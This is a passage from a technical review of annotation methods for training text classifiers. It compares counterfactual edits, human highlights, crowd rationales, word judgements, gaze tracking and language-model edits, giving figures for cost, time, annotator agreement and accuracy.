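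The low inference figures are based on BERT's labels rather than a person's. If BERT mislabels a correct edit, the edit counts as a failure. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, BERT assigned the right label to only 61 percent of human inference edits, so even careful human editors might not score much higher on a test like this.

The opposite error matters more for training. If BERT relies on genre, a language model can change BERT's answer by replacing "horror" with "romance". Retrying until the answer changes makes such edits more likely to be accepted. They explain BERT well because they reveal what it depends on, but they are bad training examples. *Macro* (2026), a study of counterfactuals in several languages, uses the same model to write the edits and judge whether they succeeded, so a mistake about what the label means could affect both the edits and the judgments.

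Wang and colleagues report that adding their edits to the training data improved classifiers on both the original test sets and human-edited texts. The improvement on human-edited texts is reassuring, because edits that only fooled BERT should not help there. But this is weaker evidence than a test on text from another source, because human edits of film reviews are also about films.

### Asking a language model to mark the words

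A language model can also do the highlighting. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), the model classifies a film review and a counterfactual version of it, then compares the two and names the "top 3 most important words" behind its first decision. The comparison should steer the model toward words that change the label, rather than words like "horror" that appear in both versions.

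This request asks the model to explain its own decision, so a good answer would be faithful to the model. It is not quite the right request for training another classifier. Zaidan and colleagues asked their annotators for the words that would tell someone not to see the film. A developer could give a language model that instruction instead and judge its answers as one would judge a person's highlights.

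The language model would then have an advantage over the small classifiers whose attributions Choi and colleagues and Wen and colleagues used, because it was trained on a lot of other text, where "horror" is also the name of a genre that many people enjoy. Its marks can therefore add information that the labels lack, although it may have learned spurious associations of its own. A noise test would help show how good its marks are.

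## What each kind of feedback costs and how reliable it is

A substitute for counterfactual editing is only useful if it saves time or money. Researchers have measured the cost of human edits and highlights fairly well but have rarely compared methods at equal cost.

### The price of an edit

In Kaushik and colleagues' 2019 pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a film review and four minutes to revise a sentence for natural language inference. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and collecting all the data cost $10,778.14. At five minutes per film review, the pay comes to $7.80 an hour, slightly above the US federal minimum wage.

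Two workers revised each of the 2,500 reviews, which at these rates cost about $3,250 and took 417 hours. The researchers kept only one revision per review, so each of the 2,440 usable ones cost about $1.33. That leaves roughly $7,500 for inference, or 83 cents for each of the 9,064 edits they kept, including the checks. If workers had earned the stated $0.65 for every inference edit and each of its three checkers had earned $0.15, inference alone would have cost $11,000. But each task asked for two edits, so a single payment probably covered both. These figures exclude the four weeks the researchers spent inspecting reviews.

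### Highlighting while reading

Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators: two of the paper's authors and two paid students. Each annotator labelled one set of 50 reviews, and both labelled and highlighted another. The table converts their speeds to times for a review of average length.

| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio | Highlights per review | Extra time per highlight |
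|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 62 s | 99 s | 1.6 | 5.0 | 7 s |
| Second student | 28 s | 124 s | 4.5 | 10.1 | 10 s |
| First author | 37 s | 71 s | 1.9 | 6.5 | 5 s |
| Second author | 104 s | 248 s | 2.4 | 11.4 | 13 s |

The student with the high ratio of 4.5 labelled fastest and needed only about two minutes to label and highlight a review. The second author, whose ratio was 2.4, took twice as long.

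All four were faster than the editors, even though they had more to read. The edited reviews had at most 329 tokens, whereas a typical review in Zaidan and colleagues' collection has about 700 words.

Highlighting adds relatively little time to labeling because a reader has to find evidence for the label anyway. For the same reason, highlighting reviews that already have labels may save little time over doing both jobs together. When the annotators were given the labels, the two authors worked faster than when they did both jobs, but the two students did not. A developer who expects to want highlights should therefore ask for them along with the labels. Zaidan and colleagues also suggest asking for highlights only on the rarer labels, where a classifier has the fewest examples to learn from.

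### Crowd workers who justify their answers

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, found that asking for rationales added even less time. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a web page was relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support their answer. The researchers expected this to take longer and paid double for it in their pilot study. But workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without, so the main study paid five cents for either version.

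These experienced workers were only 8 percent of the total but did about half of the work. Newcomers were slower and took longer to get used to the version with excerpts. Copying one passage is also less work than marking five to eleven phrases. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, give this as one reason their times differ from those of Zaidan and colleagues. An excerpt of that length is also coarser feedback, since in a film review it could easily contain both "boring" and "horror".

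Asking workers for excerpts improved the labels even though the researchers didn't use the excerpts' content. A single worker's judgement was right 65 percent of the time without an excerpt and 80 percent with one, perhaps because workers who have to justify an answer read more carefully. Combining five judgements without excerpts by majority vote gave 84 percent accuracy, while combining three with excerpts gave nearly 90 percent. At the experienced workers' pace, the five judgements take 135 seconds in total and the three take 87.

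Where single labels are unreliable, asking annotators for evidence can improve the labels enough to justify the added cost, even before anyone trains a classifier on that evidence. Film review labels have less room for improvement, because Zaidan and colleagues' annotators already labelled between 92 and 97 percent of the reviews correctly.

### Judging single words

The quickest feedback is a judgement on one word. In Raghavan and colleagues' *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*, people took 2.8 seconds on average to decide whether a word was relevant to a topic and 14.3 seconds to label a document. But they found words slightly harder to judge, rating them 3.8 for ease and documents 4.2, where 5 is very easy. One participant dismissed "ct" as irrelevant to company earnings and realised only after reading the documents that it stood for cents.

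Judging words can take less expertise than classifying documents. Another participant had no background in finance and often confused reports on earnings with reports on acquisitions, but recognised 14 of the 20 most useful words, with five false alarms. The researchers had chosen those 20 words by how well they predicted the labels, so a good score doesn't prove that people can tell opinion words from spurious ones.

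### A budget for film reviews

Suppose labelling one review takes one unit of time. If highlighting doubles that time, annotating 800 reviews with labels and highlights takes as long as annotating 1,600 with labels alone. The table gives Zaidan and colleagues' accuracies, in percent, and the time each option takes at three ratios.

| Reviews | Highlighted | Accuracy | Cost at 1.6 times | Cost at 2 times | Cost at 4.5 times |
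|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 86.9 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 800 | 400 | 89.2 | 1,040 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 800 | 800 | 89.3 | 1,280 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 88.5 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 91.7 | 2,080 | 2,400 | 4,400 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 92.2 | 2,560 | 3,200 | 7,200 |

If a highlighted review costs twice as much as a labelled one, highlighting all 800 reviews is about as good a use of the budget as labelling 1,600. If it costs 4.5 times as much, highlighting the 800 costs more than twice as much as labelling 1,600, and the extra labels are the better choice.

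Highlighting only half of the reviews is a better trade-off between time and accuracy. With 800 reviews, it lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point. It saves a quarter of the time if labelling and highlighting a review takes twice as long as labelling it alone. It also takes less time than labelling 1,600 reviews whenever that ratio is below three, as it was for three of the four annotators.

Even the student with a ratio of 4.5 could highlight some reviews within the budget. Labelling 800 reviews and highlighting 200 of them would take 1,500 units. Zaidan and colleagues found that highlighting 200 reviews significantly improved accuracy for training sets of up to 1,200 reviews.

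The calculation assumes that labeling takes annotators' time, but the labels in this collection came from the reviewers' own ratings. A developer with labels like these should use all of them and spend the whole budget on something else. The accuracies in the table are also in-domain, so they leave out any benefit on texts from other sources, where highlighting has looked most useful.

Editing a short review takes five minutes, in which someone working at these annotators' speeds could label between three and eleven long ones. The experiments on edits compared them with equal numbers of ordinary texts, and a comparison at equal annotation time would probably have favoured the ordinary texts more.

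Metzner and colleagues found that extra pathology reports helped more than an equal number of highlighted passages, but their comparison has the opposite bias. The specialists made the highlights while checking diagnoses that a program had suggested, and after reading a report, marking a short passage in it is much quicker than reading another one. The study gives no annotation times, so we can't tell from it which option is better per hour.

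### Recording where people look

Readers usually look at the evidence whether or not they mark it, and Zaidan and colleagues suggested in 2007 that eye tracking might collect rationales passively. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with ordinary webcams. Participants read short passages to find the answer to a question, and the researchers checked whether they spent more time reading the words of the answer than other words. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the average scores for English, Spanish and German ranged from 59 to 73.

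That is a weak signal, especially since the researchers had first averaged different participants' reading times. Better recordings would help, since a group of volunteers whose webcams tracked their eyes more accurately reached median scores of 77 to 81. But accuracy also depends on things a developer can't easily control, such as whether people wear glasses. In a test with ten people using the same laptop in the same room, the software's accuracy averaged 54 percent for those without glasses and 20 percent for those with them.

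Laboratory equipment is more precise, but Brandl and colleagues say it costs at least as much as collecting rationales. It can also be too coarse for single words. *Unknown Word Detection for English as a Second Language (ESL) Learners* (2025) reports that most eye trackers have an error of 0.2 to 1.1 degrees. At a distance of 60 centimetres, 1.1 degrees is more than a centimetre on the screen, enough to mistake one word or line for its neighbour. Readers also shift their posture, and the measurements drift over several minutes.

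*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses a cheaper method, in which annotators uncover the text with their mouse as they read. It works remotely and without a camera. The dataset contains the reading behaviour of three annotators for each of 1,000 items. The annotators judged which of two texts they preferred and gave rationales.

Even precise gaze recordings would not be rationales. In Brandl and colleagues' data, people who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer wrongly, so a long look can be a sign of confusion. Someone reading a film review also has to read the plot summary, including the word "horror", before deciding that it doesn't matter. Kamp and colleagues cite only one experiment on training with gaze, and in it eye-tracking data mostly did not help with working out what pronouns refer to.

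A recent result with images is more encouraging, as long as training does not follow people's gaze too strictly. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) describes training a model on reasoning written by a larger model that had access to people's gaze data. Using all of the gaze data as a constraint, rather than a subset, made the trained model's focus more like people's but lowered accuracy. Treating gaze as a flexible guide gave the best accuracy.

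### What attention and language models cost

Attention-selected words need no annotator, but someone has to train the network that selects them and check the result. Training a small network doesn't take long. Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned one in three to four minutes on about 4,000 sentences and in seven to eight hours on 549,000 inference pairs. Attention supervision did not slow training.

Checking takes more computing. A noise test like Kaushik and colleagues', with ten levels of noise on the chosen words and ten on the others, requires retraining the classifier 20 times. At Kamp and colleagues' speeds, that would take a little over an hour on the small dataset but about 150 hours on the large one. A person could instead highlight a sample of texts for comparison, but that brings back some of the annotation cost that attention was supposed to avoid.

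Language model providers charge by the token. In 2019, a worker earned $0.65 for revising a review. A model that reads a 400-token review and writes a revision of the same length would cost that much only at about $800 per million tokens, or about $80 if it used ten times as many tokens to reason and retry. Commercial models usually cost far less than $800 per million tokens, so writing the edit is unlikely to be the main expense. Three human checks at 2019 rates cost $0.45, more than two thirds of the price of a human revision.

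Good software can make the checks faster. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model writes counterfactual versions of a sentence and a person accepts or corrects their labels. The 18 participants each labelled about 70 items in a 25-minute session. When the tool showed the unchanged words in grey and the changed ones in black, they each labelled about 85, or one every 18 seconds. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took four minutes to write an inference edit.

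The two tasks are not quite equivalent. Participants used their own interpretation of each label, so no answer was wrong, whereas a checker of inference edits has to apply a fixed definition. Participants also tended to skip the grey text, which saves time, but a checker who skips the unchanged part of a review could miss praise that contradicts the new label.

### Why the agreement figures do not compare

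Kaushik and colleagues measured how much two editors' changes to the same review overlapped. They marked every position where an editor replaced or inserted words, then divided the number of positions both editors changed by the number at least one changed. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, averaged 25.5 percent. It fell from 41.6 percent for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2 percent for those with more than 300.

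Zaidan and colleagues count two highlights as matching if they share any part. By this measure, their annotators seem to agree much better, with between 40 and 80 percent of one annotator's highlights matching one of the other's, depending on the pair. If one person marks "badly directed, badly acted and boring" in the "Second Name" review and another marks only "boring", this measure counts them as agreeing completely. Their Jaccard similarity is 17 percent, because they share one word out of six.

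The range of 40 to 80 percent also reflects differences in thoroughness more than disagreement, because both extremes come from the same two people. The second author highlighted 80 percent of the passages that the first student had marked, while the first student highlighted 40 percent of the second author's. The student made only 5 highlights per review and the author made 11.4, so the lower figure could hardly have been much higher.

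Editors may do good work even when there is little overlap in the positions they change. For example, one editor can replace "fantastic" with "dreadful", while another inserts "supposed to be" in front of it. Both edits deal with the same evidence, and both can be correct. This variety may even make incomplete editing less harmful.

For single words, Raghavan and colleagues report a third measure, Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It averaged a respectable 0.68, ranging from 0.50 for company earnings to 0.86 for a hurricane, but it cannot be ranked against either of the other figures.

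### Missing and conflicting highlights

Annotators leave out evidence, some much more than others. This may matter less for training than it seems. After simulating a lazy annotator, Zaidan and colleagues suspected that real lazy annotators might even be preferable, because the most noticeable evidence is the quickest to find. Their timings fit this, though four annotators are too few to settle the matter. The two who marked the fewest passages spent five to seven extra seconds on each, compared with ten to thirteen for the other two.

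Omissions do more harm if training penalises or deletes unmarked words than if it uses contrast examples, which make no claim about them.

Two people can also mark the same words for opposite reasons. In four cases, a passage that one of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators marked as evidence for a positive label overlapped with one that another marked as evidence for a negative label. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A score based only on position would count these overlaps as agreement.

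When several people highlight the same text, a developer has to combine their marks. The developer can take the union, which includes every word that anyone marked, or the intersection, which includes only the words that everyone marked. Kamp and colleagues prefer the union for hate speech because it gave larger relative gains for three of four models and equal gains for the fourth. The table converts their results into approximate F1 scores, in percent.

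| Model | Union: before | Union: after | Intersection: before | Intersection: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Pythia | 58.2 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| ModernBERT | 49.9 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 62.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 54.2 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 55.2 |

The final scores were slightly higher with the intersection than with the union for Pythia and ModernBERT, and practically equal for the other two models. The gains look larger with the union mainly because the models started from lower scores. Those "before" scores don't depend on the highlights, which are the only difference between the two versions of the dataset, so they should differ only by chance variation between the three training runs.

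The union is still a sensible default for methods that penalise unmarked words, because it leaves less evidence unmarked. But both ways of combining highlights require several people to read each text. One thorough annotator may provide similar coverage more cheaply. The second author's highlights overlapped with 68 to 80 percent of those made by each of the other three.

### The mechanisms compared

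The times in this table come from different tasks and groups of people, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

| Mechanism | Human time | What the classifier learns from | Extra training machinery | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labelled texts | About 0.5 to 2 minutes per film review | More examples from the same source | None | Spurious features remain |
| Counterfactual editing | 5 minutes per film review, 4 per inference sentence | A new text with a different label | None | Editors leave some relevant words unchanged |
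| Highlighting | About 1 to 4 minutes per film review, including the label | Which words support the label | Contrast examples, a penalty, a second task or an extractor | Evidence goes unmarked, or the network satisfies the penalty without using the highlighted words |
| Judging single words | 3 seconds per word | Which words matter across all texts | Rescaled features or constraints on predictions | Words lose their context |
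| Gaze | Normal reading time, plus setting up the tracker | Where people looked | Matching gaze to words, then the same as for highlighting | Long looks can mean confusion, and tracking is imprecise |
| Attention | None to select words, some to check them | Which words another network attended to | A trained network, then the same as for highlighting | The selection repeats the network's spurious features |
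| Edits by a language model | About 18 seconds to check a short text | A new text with an intended label | A language model and a filter for failed edits | The new label is wrong |
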